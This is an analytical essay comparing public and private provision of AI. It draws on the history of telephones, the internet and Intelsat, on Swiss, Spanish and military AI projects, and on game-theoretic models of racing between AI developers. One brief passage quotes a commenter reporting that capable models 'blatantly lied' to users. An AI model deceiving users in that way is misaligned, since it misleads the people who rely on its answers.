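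In 1914 the United States had almost ten telephones for every 100 people, while Britain had fewer than two. The licences are a better explanation for this gap than state operation, which cannot account for most of it because private companies had run most British telephones until 1912. Janson and Yoo report that public agencies across Europe tried to protect their telegraphs from telephone competition, even when they owned both.

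After the Second World War, the Treasury limited how much the Post Office could invest, and British customers often waited months for a line or had to share one with a neighbour. The Post Office did have good engineers. During the war, Tommy Flowers and his colleagues at its research station had built Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, to help break German codes.

AT&T could borrow or sell shares without a finance ministry's approval. Like electric utilities before deregulation, it charged regulated prices that included a return on its capital. This gave AT&T a steady income and a reason to keep building, sometimes more than customers needed.

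The American system served cities well but was less reliable for farms. The share of farms with telephones fell from 39% in 1920 to 25% in 1940, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. Much of the rural equipment had deteriorated during the Depression. From 1949 the federal government improved access without running a telephone service itself, by offering cheap loans to rural telephone companies and cooperatives, which then connected most of the remaining farms.

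### How telephone bills paid for Bell Labs

AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, jointly owned Bell Labs, which opened in 1925. AT&T paid for research from a fee it charged its local telephone companies. The fee was 4.5% of their revenue at the time of the 1918 takeover and lower in later decades. Western Electric paid for product development and recovered the cost when it sold equipment to the same local companies. Regulators allowed telephone rates to cover most of these costs, so subscribers supported Bell Labs through their bills, much as taxpayers support a public laboratory. Bell Labs also earned income from military contracts.

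This arrangement suited basic research. Nobody knew which branch of science would improve telephones, but AT&T was so large that some part of it could probably use whatever its researchers discovered. In 1950 Bell Labs employed about 6,000 people, a third of them professional scientists and engineers (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). Its inventions included the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954.

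A secure monopoly was less good at bringing inventions to customers. Bell engineers described the basic idea of cellular telephones in 1947, but commercial cellular service did not begin in the United States until 1983. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) caused much of the delay by taking decades to make enough radio frequencies available. Japan's state-owned telephone company had opened a cellular network in Tokyo in 1979, and the Nordic countries' state operators followed in 1981. State ownership did not prevent these operators from selling a new service before the privately owned AT&T did.

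### What the 1956 decree released

In 1949 the US government sued AT&T for monopolising the market for telephone equipment. It wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which would be split into three competing companies. The Department of Defense lobbied against this because it considered AT&T vital to national defence. The government and AT&T settled in 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license all its existing patents without charge and stay out of other industries.

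The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents, and more than half had their main uses outside telecommunications. The decree gave economists an unusual chance to study the effect of opening a company's technology without also breaking up the company.

The published version of the study, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), compares Bell patents with closely matched patents from other owners. It measures later invention by how often new patents cite the old ones. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until 1956, when the Bell patents began to receive more. According to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), the gap closed around 1960 or 1961, about when the Bell patents in the comparison expired.

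In the 2017 version, citations from other companies rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations, over the first five years. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, while those from large old companies rose by only about 6%. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's dollars. This estimate is rough because a citation does not show that a patent led to a useful product.

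The increase occurred entirely outside telecommunications. AT&T's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use Bell's technology for free but had almost no customers. In electronics, where AT&T did not control the customers, free access to the transistor patents helped new companies start. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said that the antitrust suit had allowed the commercial semiconductor industry to really get started.

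AT&T itself did only slightly less follow-on work on the licensed patents, probably because its regulated income did not depend on them. An AI company without a guaranteed return might cut its research much more if it had to share the results. Compulsory patent licensing would also achieve less in AI, because much of a developer's advantage is in its weights and unpublished methods. Making a company publish its weights would be closer to the 1956 remedy, but nobody could recall a dangerous model afterwards.

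### Selling the state telephone companies

Britain sold just over half of British Telecom in 1984. It also created a regulator and licensed a competitor at about the same time, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of the sale. Developing countries offer better evidence because many later adopted these reforms in different orders and combinations.

State telephone companies in Africa and Latin America performed badly. In 1981 Africa had an average of 0.8 telephones per 100 people and Latin America 5.5, compared with 83.7 in the United States. Poverty explains part of this difference, but many people who were willing to pay could not get a line.

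Wallsten (2001), in *An Econometric Analysis of Telecom Competition, Privatization, and Regulation*, studied 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. He used a fixed-effects model, which compares each country with itself over time to remove the effect of permanent differences between countries, and controlled for income, population and other conditions. He measured competition by the number of mobile operators that the main telephone company did not own. The figures below come from the working paper, Wallsten (1999). The countries in it averaged 4.45 main telephone lines per 100 people.

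| Reform | Main lines per 100 people | Payphones per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional mobile competitor | +0.25 | +98 |
| Privatisation without a separate regulator | −1.5 | −220 |
| Privatisation with a separate regulator | −0.2 | +650 |

Competition was also associated with local calls costing about one US cent less, while privatisation had no clear relationship with price. Privatisation was associated with fewer main lines, but a separate regulator removed most of that loss. Connection capacity, the number of lines the network could support, rose slightly when a country had both a privatised company and a separate regulator.

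These are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way. As Wallsten points out, governments may privatise a company because its service is already poor, which would make privatisation look harmful. His data also treat the sale of a small stake the same as a full sale, and record only whether a separate regulator existed, not what powers it had. Estache, Goicoechea and Manacorda warn that data on competition often describe what the law allows, which may not match what happens in practice. They also consider a regulator's independence largely subjective.

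The result for competition is the most convincing because other evidence supports it. Across 86 developing countries between 1985 and 1999, fixed networks tended to grow faster where governments allowed competition in digital mobile service. Wallsten therefore criticises governments that give a newly privatised company a temporary monopoly to raise its sale price. Customers may wait longer for better service as a result. A government that gave one AI company exclusive rights to serve the public sector would risk the same delay.

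### How the internet passed to private carriers

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network started in 1969 by the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) that linked computers at universities and laboratories. It divided messages into small packets so that many users could share the same lines. A private contractor built the switching equipment, and AT&T leased out the lines. In the early 1970s ARPA tried to hand the network over to AT&T, which declined.

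ARPA also funded TCP/IP, a set of rules that lets separate networks exchange data, and published it for anyone to use. The 1956 decree helped TCP/IP spread by keeping AT&T out of the computer business. AT&T therefore licensed its Unix operating system to universities cheaply, and the University of California at Berkeley distributed a version that included TCP/IP.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds research, opened its own network, NSFNET, in 1986 to connect supercomputing centres. It soon became congested. In 1987 the NSF chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to rebuild the network's backbone (the main long-distance lines) with IBM and the telephone company MCI. The new lines opened in 1988 and carried about 27 times as much data as the old ones. Merit and its partners had upgraded them again by 1992.

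The NSF limited the backbone to research and education, so private networks grew up to carry other traffic for businesses. In 1991 three of these networks set up an exchange where commercial traffic could pass between them. Because of the NSF's restriction, they did not have to compete with a subsidised service for this traffic.

The handover to commercial providers was less orderly. Merit, IBM and MCI had created a non-profit company, ANS, to operate the backbone, and ANS set up a profit-making subsidiary that sold commercial access to the same infrastructure. Rivals complained that this gave ANS an unfair advantage, and Congress held hearings in 1992. The NSF then paid for exchange points where any carrier could connect, and subsidised regional university networks while they moved to commercial providers. It retired the backbone on 30 April 1995. By then the internet connected more than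 50,000 networks, and the NSF had spent about $200 million on the programme.

The federal agencies were good at paying for early research, setting open standards and buying a service before it had a commercial market. They never had to set prices for millions of households or answer their complaints. They also withdrew only after competing carriers were ready, whereas Burleson had taken over a mature service almost overnight.

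Security was a weakness of the early internet. Its users mostly trusted one another, and the agencies did not make strong security a condition of joining. In November 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program disabled several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of those on the internet. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency funded an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, but many insecure systems were already in use.

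### Intelsat

Countries instead owned and operated communications satellites together through Intelsat, a consortium that eleven of them founded in August 1964. Comsat, a private corporation that Congress had created in 1962, represented the United States. Telephone companies could hold half of Comsat's shares, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. State telephone monopolies represented most other Intelsat members.

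A member's investment and voting power depended on how much it expected to use the satellites. Comsat began with 61% of the votes and managed the system. Important decisions needed the support of other members holding a further 12.5%, so Comsat could not make them alone.

Other countries disliked American control, and a permanent agreement changed the rules in 1973. Votes on the board still depended on how much each member used the system, but no member could cast more than 40% of them. A separate assembly gave each government one vote on general policy, and Intelsat's own staff took over management from Comsat. The United States gave up its majority but kept the largest share, and American companies kept winning much of the work of building the satellites.

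Intelsat provided a good service. Its first satellite, Early Bird, could carry 240 telephone calls in 1965. By July 1969 its satellites covered the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian oceans, in time to broadcast the first Moon landing around the world. The yearly charge for a basic telephone channel fell from $32,000 in 1965 to less than $5,000 in the early 1980s. Members paid the same charge on busy and quiet routes, which helped poor countries that a profit-seeking operator might have ignored.

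The arrangement also protected Intelsat from competition. Members had to consult it before using another international system, to ensure that the other system would not cause it significant economic harm. The United States began to allow private rivals in 1984, and one of them, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988. The first optical-fibre cable across the Atlantic opened the same year and took much of the telephone traffic. In 2000 the United States passed a law to restrict Intelsat's access to the US market unless it privatised.

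Intelsat became an ordinary company in July 2001, and a small intergovernmental body remained to protect service to poorer countries. Private equity investors bought Intelsat in 2005, and successive owners had it borrow heavily. It filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020 owing about $15 billion, and the Luxembourg satellite company SES bought it in 2025. Its satellites kept working throughout, so the financial failure hurt lenders much more than users.

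Some researchers have proposed Intelsat as a model for an international AI project. Intelsat shows that a technological leader will sometimes share control to gain partners and customers. However, the Soviet Union stayed out and helped set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, so Intelsat never had to manage the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

### A warning or a precedent?

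In his R Street Institute commentary, Adam Thierer treats the history of communications as a warning. He says regulators protected established companies, controlled prices and entry, and left consumers with fewer options. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who thought that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies it relies on. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, and helped abolish it. Schneier and Sanders see a precedent in much the same history, arguing that national laboratories and similar American institutions produced world-shaping innovations in telecommunications, spaceflight and nuclear power.

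Thierer is right that protecting companies from competition is harmful. AT&T refused to connect other makers' telephones until the FCC overruled it in 1968, and Wallsten's results also support competition. But AT&T and the airlines were private, so their history is evidence against protected monopolies, whoever owns them, and only indirectly against public ownership. Thierer also credits the growth of the internet to entrepreneurs who were free to experiment, but doesn't mention that it depended on public money for its first two decades. The government takeover of 1918 would have been a better example. He discussed it in a 1994 article on the Bell monopoly but leaves it out of his case against public AI.

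His warning about freedom of speech has more support. While Burleson controlled the telephones, he also used wartime law to keep socialist and anti-war publications out of the mail, and critics accused him of censoring the wires. Private ownership does not fully protect users either. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies secretly gave the government copies of most of the international telegrams they handled. Still, a private company can refuse and go to court, which a department of the same government usually cannot do.

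Schneier and Sanders's telecommunications example also needs qualifying. The transistor came from a private monopoly's laboratory, although the monopoly's customers had little choice about funding it. ARPANET and NSFNET are better examples of public provision, since federal agencies started both and decided what they were for. But neither agency sold a product to the general public, while Schneier and Sanders want public successors to OpenAI and Anthropic to keep making products. State telephone companies are a closer precedent for that. Some launched mobile networks before any American firm did, while others left customers waiting years for a line.

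## Whether governments can build and run AI services

A government can offer an AI service by training a frontier model, training a smaller model, or hosting another developer's open-weight model. Several governments have trained smaller models or hosted open-weight ones, but none has announced a frontier model of its own. Cost is the most obvious obstacle to training one.

### What one frontier developer spends

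Anthropic published its accounts when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its costs are unusually well documented. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts its computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. The bill then grew quickly. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that computing and infrastructure expenses for the nine months to September rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from the same months of 2025. That implies a bill of about $18.8 billion for the nine months, or $25 billion a year at the same rate. The company has committed to more than $70 billion of computing spending over the next 12 months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

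Schneier and Sanders point out that Congress already manages a $200 billion research and development portfolio, and they call frontier AI a gap in it. The cost of one company's computing would take up a large part of that portfolio.

| Anthropic's computing | Amount | Share of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026, doubled | $17.9 billion | 9% |
| Nine months to September 2026, at a yearly rate | $25 billion | 12.5% |
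| Commitments for the next 12 months | Over $70 billion | Over 35% |

The federal portfolio also pays for weapons, medical research and spaceflight, so Congress could not easily divert even an eighth of it. The National Science Foundation's budget is only about $9 billion a year.

Anthropic can pay for this without taxpayers' money. It had revenue of $33.2 billion in the same nine months, and its share sale raised about $79.4 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Google, Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares. In one week, the company secured more than half of what the federal government spends on research in a year. Investors have also funded its main rival, OpenAI, which had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to press reports cited by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

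Private funding could still run short. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company has total spending commitments of about $895.4 billion. Anthropic would need yearly revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company warned investors its suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver less capacity without it. One advantage of a soft budget is that a state could keep paying through a slump.

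A government with enough money could probably get the chips it needs for advanced AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

### Civil-service pay

Governments may find it harder to hire skilled staff than to buy chips. In 2026 the main US federal pay scale topped out at just under $200,000, while leading AI companies advertised research jobs at well over $300,000 plus shares. Oreskovic expected Anthropic's share sale to make many employees and early investors billionaires.

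Schneier and Sanders propose paying the staff of a nationalised laboratory at civil-service rates and letting anyone who objects leave. Their plan assumes a financial collapse, which would also have shrunk rival offers and made this more realistic. A government that took over a healthy company on those terms would probably lose many of the staff who made the company valuable.

Governments can also pay outside their normal salary scales. The contractors that run most US national laboratories do not have to follow federal pay grades. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000 and has hired researchers from the leading companies, but it needs far fewer researchers than a frontier developer does.

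### Three routes and their costs

Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware calculates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on these in the first half of 2026, while serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing bill. In the whole of 2025, it spent $4.1 billion on training its models, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. A government that hosts a published model avoids most of these costs.

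The costs in the table for the two cheaper routes assume that a chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Route | Rough computing cost | Capability | Users so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Billions of dollars a year | The best available | None, since no government has done it |
| Train a smaller public model | $12 million to $18 million for one the size of Apertus | Behind company models a year older | Researchers, some public offices and companies |
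| Host an open-weight model | About $140,000 a year for each eight-chip server | Some months behind the frontier | Officials, researchers and some of the public |

Staff, data and failed experiments add to all three. Hosting costs rise as more people use the service, while the cost of a training run stays the same.

### Apertus, a public model from Switzerland

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the language model Apertus in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). They trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). About 40% of the text was not in English.

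The team followed stricter rules on data than most developers. It left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and it applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older copies of the web. It also trained the model with the Goldfish objective, which ignores some tokens when measuring the model's errors and so makes it harder for the model to memorize long passages. The team published its code, data-preparation scripts and intermediate versions of the model along with the weights, so outsiders can check each step.

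By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, close to the team's own estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are about three times higher.

The main run took about 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 chips. The team thinks a repeat, allowing for interruptions, would need about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or nearly 9 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, these figures imply a cost of $12 million to $18 million. A critic quoted in SwissCommunity complained that the project had cost ten million Swiss francs, which is roughly consistent with this range, although it is unclear what his figure covers. Anthropic spent over 300 times as much on training, research and internal computing in half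 a year.

The supercomputer, Alps, had never handled such a large job. A faulty graphics driver made its performance unpredictable, and a bug in the operating system crashed some of its machines. The centre's engineers fixed both with help from suppliers. A public computing centre can evidently run a long training job, at least on this scale.

The team compared the finished model with others on standard tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in English, and Global-MMLU has similar questions in many languages. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, so a lower score is better.

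| Model | Developer | MMLU (%) | Global-MMLU (%) | HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 69.6 | 62.7 | 31.9 |
| Apertus 8B | Swiss public institutions | 60.9 | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 87.5 | 77.8 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 86.6 | 77.7 | 10.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | 77.9 | 61.3 | 22.5 |
| Salamandra 7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | 52.4 | 43.1 | 14.5 |

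The Meta and Alibaba models were nine to twelve months older than Apertus and still scored far higher on the exam questions. But Apertus had the highest score of the 20 models that the team compared on a multilingual test of common sense.

Computing power for the main training run does not explain the gap, because Meta trained its own 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, on about the same amount of text. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 scored 75.9% on MMLU and Apertus scored 65.2%. The Swiss team spread its text over many more languages and excluded more of the web, which may account for some of the difference. It had also not yet used the reinforcement learning that had improved most rivals in mathematics and coding. More money and more experience would both help with that.

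The Apertus team did not try to make the model resist determined attempts to get around its safeguards. Anyone who downloads the weights can strip the safeguards out, so the team left this protection to whoever deploys the model. A canton or hospital that adopts a public model may therefore take on safety work that a company would do for its API customers.

### Who uses Apertus

Some early users called Apertus "unusable". A year after its launch, it had been downloaded more than four million times and had found real uses, but still had weaknesses on key tasks, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person may download a model several times and never run it. A member of the project told the IT firm ti&m that the team cannot fully track who uses Apertus.

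Most of the known public users have sensitive documents. The canton of Ticino built an in-house translation service on Apertus to keep control of its data, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The Federal Supreme Court has run a pilot. A chatbot about the city of Zurich allows a more direct comparison with a commercial model, because its developer, the web agency Liip, runs the main version on a low-cost OpenAI model and an open-source version on Apertus.

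The team updated Apertus in July 2026. Version 1.5 accepts images and audio as well as text, and CSCS (2026) promises regular updates over the coming years. In September the private Swiss company Proton added it to its AI assistant, Lumo, and began passing on feedback from users who agree to share it, which a public laboratory could not easily get for itself. Moneycab's *Proton will Apertus in seinen KI-Assistenten integrieren* explains that academic models usually lack such feedback, while leading companies get it from millions of people.

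A larger version of Apertus is due in 2027. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, defends the expense by arguing that Switzerland cannot count on access to foreign AI. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* gives the example of Anthropic blocking Claude in June because of US export controls. But Apertus does not make Switzerland fully independent of foreign AI. The team used one of Alibaba's models to score Apertus's answers against a charter of eleven principles it had written for Apertus.

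### Spain, Singapore and a European consortium

The state-backed Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Spain's Salamandra models from scratch on 35 European languages. They are part of a government programme to provide AI in Spanish and the country's other official languages. The 7-billion-parameter version did worse than the smaller Apertus model on both exams, but it complied with fewer harmful requests.

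AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first versions of its SEA-LION model from scratch. It later found it more practical to adapt models from Meta, Google and Alibaba to South-East Asian languages, and it has also adapted Apertus. Adapting a model costs much less than training a new one, and Singapore can switch to a better base model when one appears.

European countries have divided their resources among many national models. As a result, according to Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, no single project had enough computing power to build a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers, less than twice what Apertus used. Tan and colleagues support public AI but call the consortium's models unremarkable in quality beside the leading open-weight ones.

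### NIPRGPT and GenAI.mil

The US Air Force tried hosting in June 2024, when its research laboratory launched a chatbot called NIPRGPT on the military's unclassified network. Anyone with a Defense Department identity card could use it to draft letters, summarise documents or write code without sending material to a public website. The laboratory ran openly available models on its own experimental software platform. Tens of thousands of people tried NIPRGPT within months.

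ChatGPT was then about 18 months old, so the laboratory had moved fairly quickly for a government body. Getting the rest of the military to accept the service was harder. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its own networks, citing data security concerns, and offered its staff other tools.

In December 2025 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil for about three million military personnel, civilians and contractors. The service started with a government version of Google's Gemini, and the department soon announced plans to add models from xAI and OpenAI. The department reported more than a million users by February 2026. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT at the end of 2025.

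The Air Force had always described NIPRGPT as an experiment to fill the gap until suitable commercial products arrived. By late 2025, companies could offer stronger models that met the military's rules for sensitive unclassified information, so the laboratory had lost its main advantage. The department's leadership also urged all staff to use GenAI.mil, so its larger number of users is weak evidence that people preferred it to NIPRGPT.

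The costs of the services are hard to compare. In July 2025 the department had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, but these covered much more than a chatbot. Civilian purchasing officials had negotiated introductory prices of $1 per agency for a year of ChatGPT and 47 cents for Gemini. These prices are far below the cost of running the services, so a government that closes its own service because of them may pay much more once its staff depend on the commercial one.

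A government can also run the interface and buy the models. Singapore's civil servants use an assistant called Pair, which a government team built on commercial models. The US General Services Administration launched a similar service, USAi, in August 2025, so that agencies could compare models from several companies. This arrangement makes it easier to replace a supplier after a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Department of War.

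### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and robotic equipment, and to train AI models on problems such as fusion energy and new materials. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The order does not propose a public chatbot or a rival to Claude and ChatGPT.

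In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. It also announced about $320 million of initial funding, a little over 1% of Anthropic's yearly computing bill. Nvidia and the software company Oracle are working with Argonne National Laboratory on a machine called Solstice, which is planned to have 100,000 chips. That would be over nine times as many as Alps has and enough to train a large model, though scientists would have to share the machine with the companies.

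The department published a list of 26 scientific challenges in February 2026, and the order required a first demonstration on at least one of them by August. A year after the order, it is much too early to tell whether American research has become more productive.

### Is public AI slow and easily captured?

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, thinks a government model "would be obsolete before it was finished". His Washington Examiner article *The government has no business in AI* (2026) responds to the commentator Ezra Klein's proposal for a public option. Nighohossian argues that the state would have to compete with very rich companies for scarce engineers and chips, that politicians would influence where it built its data centres, and that a president could influence which newspapers the model trusted.

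His prediction about obsolescence fits Apertus if the aim was to match the best models, since older company models outperformed it when it was released. But Ticino only needed a model that was good enough for translation and that it could run itself.

Healthcare.gov, the American health-insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013, gives less support than it seems to for Nighohossian's claim that officials cannot build things. Contractors built most of it, and a small team that the government brought in had it working for most users within about two months. He also mentions the US tax authority's outdated computers, but the same agency built Direct File, a free online tax service that nearly 300,000 people used in 2025 before the Trump administration ended it. Direct File supports his point about politics better than his claim about officials.

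Tan and colleagues call the objection valid but reply that well-run public institutions have produced great advances, such as GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. They also suggest that governments could support non-profit organisations or a joint venture between countries, and could get better terms for the money they already spend on AI. Some of the group work for organisations that promote or build public AI, so they are no more neutral than Nighohossian.

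Hubble is an awkward example, since it went into orbit years late with a misshapen mirror that astronauts had to correct. GPS is a good example, because the US military has run it reliably for decades and billions of people use it for free. But GPS offers much the same service from year to year, while an AI provider has to replace its main product every few months. None of Tan and colleagues' examples shows a government doing that.

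Openness gives some protection against political interference. If a Swiss government changed Apertus to favour one party, researchers could compare the new version with the old one and look for changes in the published data. They could not do this with a closed model, whether a ministry or a company ran it. Most users would never check, so the protection depends on experts and journalists doing so.

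### Invention and delivery

Governments have done better at funding new ideas and open data than at running popular AI products. In 2012, University of Toronto researchers built the image-recognition system that set off the current AI boom. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on structures that publicly funded scientists had collected over decades. Companies also produce new ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

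Tan and colleagues report that LAION, a non-profit, used public supercomputers in Germany and Italy to build open models that link images or sounds with text. One of them, CLAP, had 14 million downloads a month in January 2026, and LAION's OpenCLIP models have had more than 60 million in total. These models are much smaller than a frontier language model, so public machines had enough power to train them. OpenCLIP also reproduced a method that OpenAI had already published. One of the paper's contributors works for LAION, but download counts are fairly easy to check.

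Academic and non-profit language models are much less popular than those from companies. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had 6 million downloads a month, compared with 170,000 for a similar-sized OLMo model. Providing a language model involves making many small improvements in response to users' complaints. Companies have the users and a financial incentive to fix the problems, while a research team may get more credit for a new paper. NASA's savings with SpaceX suggest that a government can sometimes benefit from this incentive by buying a service and leaving the supplier free to improve it.

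Governments that only host other people's models depend on companies continuing to publish them. Tan and colleagues cite reports that Llama 4 will be the last of Meta's open Llama models, and Alibaba withdrew free access to a coding tool in April 2026. If companies stopped publishing models, a hosting service would be left with ageing ones and nobody who knew how to train a replacement. Switzerland would still have the team that trained Apertus, and that expertise may be worth more to the country than the model's test scores.

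## Pace of development and security against theft

A developer that spends two more months testing a model gives its rivals two months to catch up, and strict protection against theft slows down its researchers. Companies and governments both face these trade-offs. Supporters of a single government-led project argue that it could manage them more easily, because it would have no rivals at home and only one set of weights to guard.

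### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

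Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, μ, measures how much skill matters. When μ is small, a team gains more by cutting corners than by being skilled.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1.

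If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams therefore take more risk than strong ones.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ, matters. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Doing so stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety level falls to Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so the leader chooses that level. With an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level doubles to 0.4.

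The table applies the formulas to some invented values.

| Skill (μ) and enmity (e) | Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
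| μ = 5, e = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. If each team knows its own, letting them all know each other's as well is safer at μ = 1 and e = 0.5, but more dangerous at μ = 5, because two strong teams may still be close together. This is an argument against making developers publish their progress, although Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other. A regulator could avoid part of the problem by collecting the information in confidence.

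A team with no rivals would have no reason to cut safety. But if the United States merged its developers into one project and China kept its own, two teams would remain, and they might be more hostile to each other than companies are. If five teams with an enmity of 0.5 became two national projects with an enmity of 1, the risk would stay at about 67%, assuming that μ = 1 and everyone's capability is known.

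The model leaves out several things that matter for the choice between governments and companies. In the model, every team bears the full harm of a disaster, whereas a real company might bear only a small part. The model also treats all safety work as lost time, although some safety work improves the product.

### Would a single Western project race less?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, looks at such a merger in more detail. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Davidson and Hadshar call development centralised when only one project does pre-training.

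Davidson and Hadshar expect that merging Western developers into one project would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much, because teams within the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. A merger would also end what they call races to the top. Competing companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

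A commenter on the note had seen little sign of this, saying that companies had mostly published safety research with no direct use in products and that few customers seemed to care when OpenAI lost its safety team. The commenter later added that many people, themselves included, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied. This supports the point that competition rewards usefulness more reliably than safety, though users could at least see the faults in this case.

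The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the American chips in one project might increase the American lead, and a country with a large lead can slow down later without falling behind. But China could respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Pausing would also be politically difficult for a project whose official purpose was to beat China, however far ahead it was.

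The merged project might also be slower. Davidson and Hadshar expect more bureaucracy and possibly less innovation. One commenter thought progress would slow massively and that this was the most important consideration. Another argued that a laboratory's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and faulty training runs, so a single project would probably be less well run than the best of several competitors.

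The commenters disagreed about the historical evidence. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs quickly, but hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it. Supporters of one nuclear fusion reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century, and one commenter blamed this for slow progress. Another thought fusion had been waiting for better magnets and electronics. Fusion is a useful warning against backing a single design too early, but it can't show how much centralisation would slow AI.

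People who fear advanced AI may welcome a slower project. Davidson and Hadshar accept that this is reasonable, but they do not want bureaucracy to slow everything equally, because that would slow safety research too.

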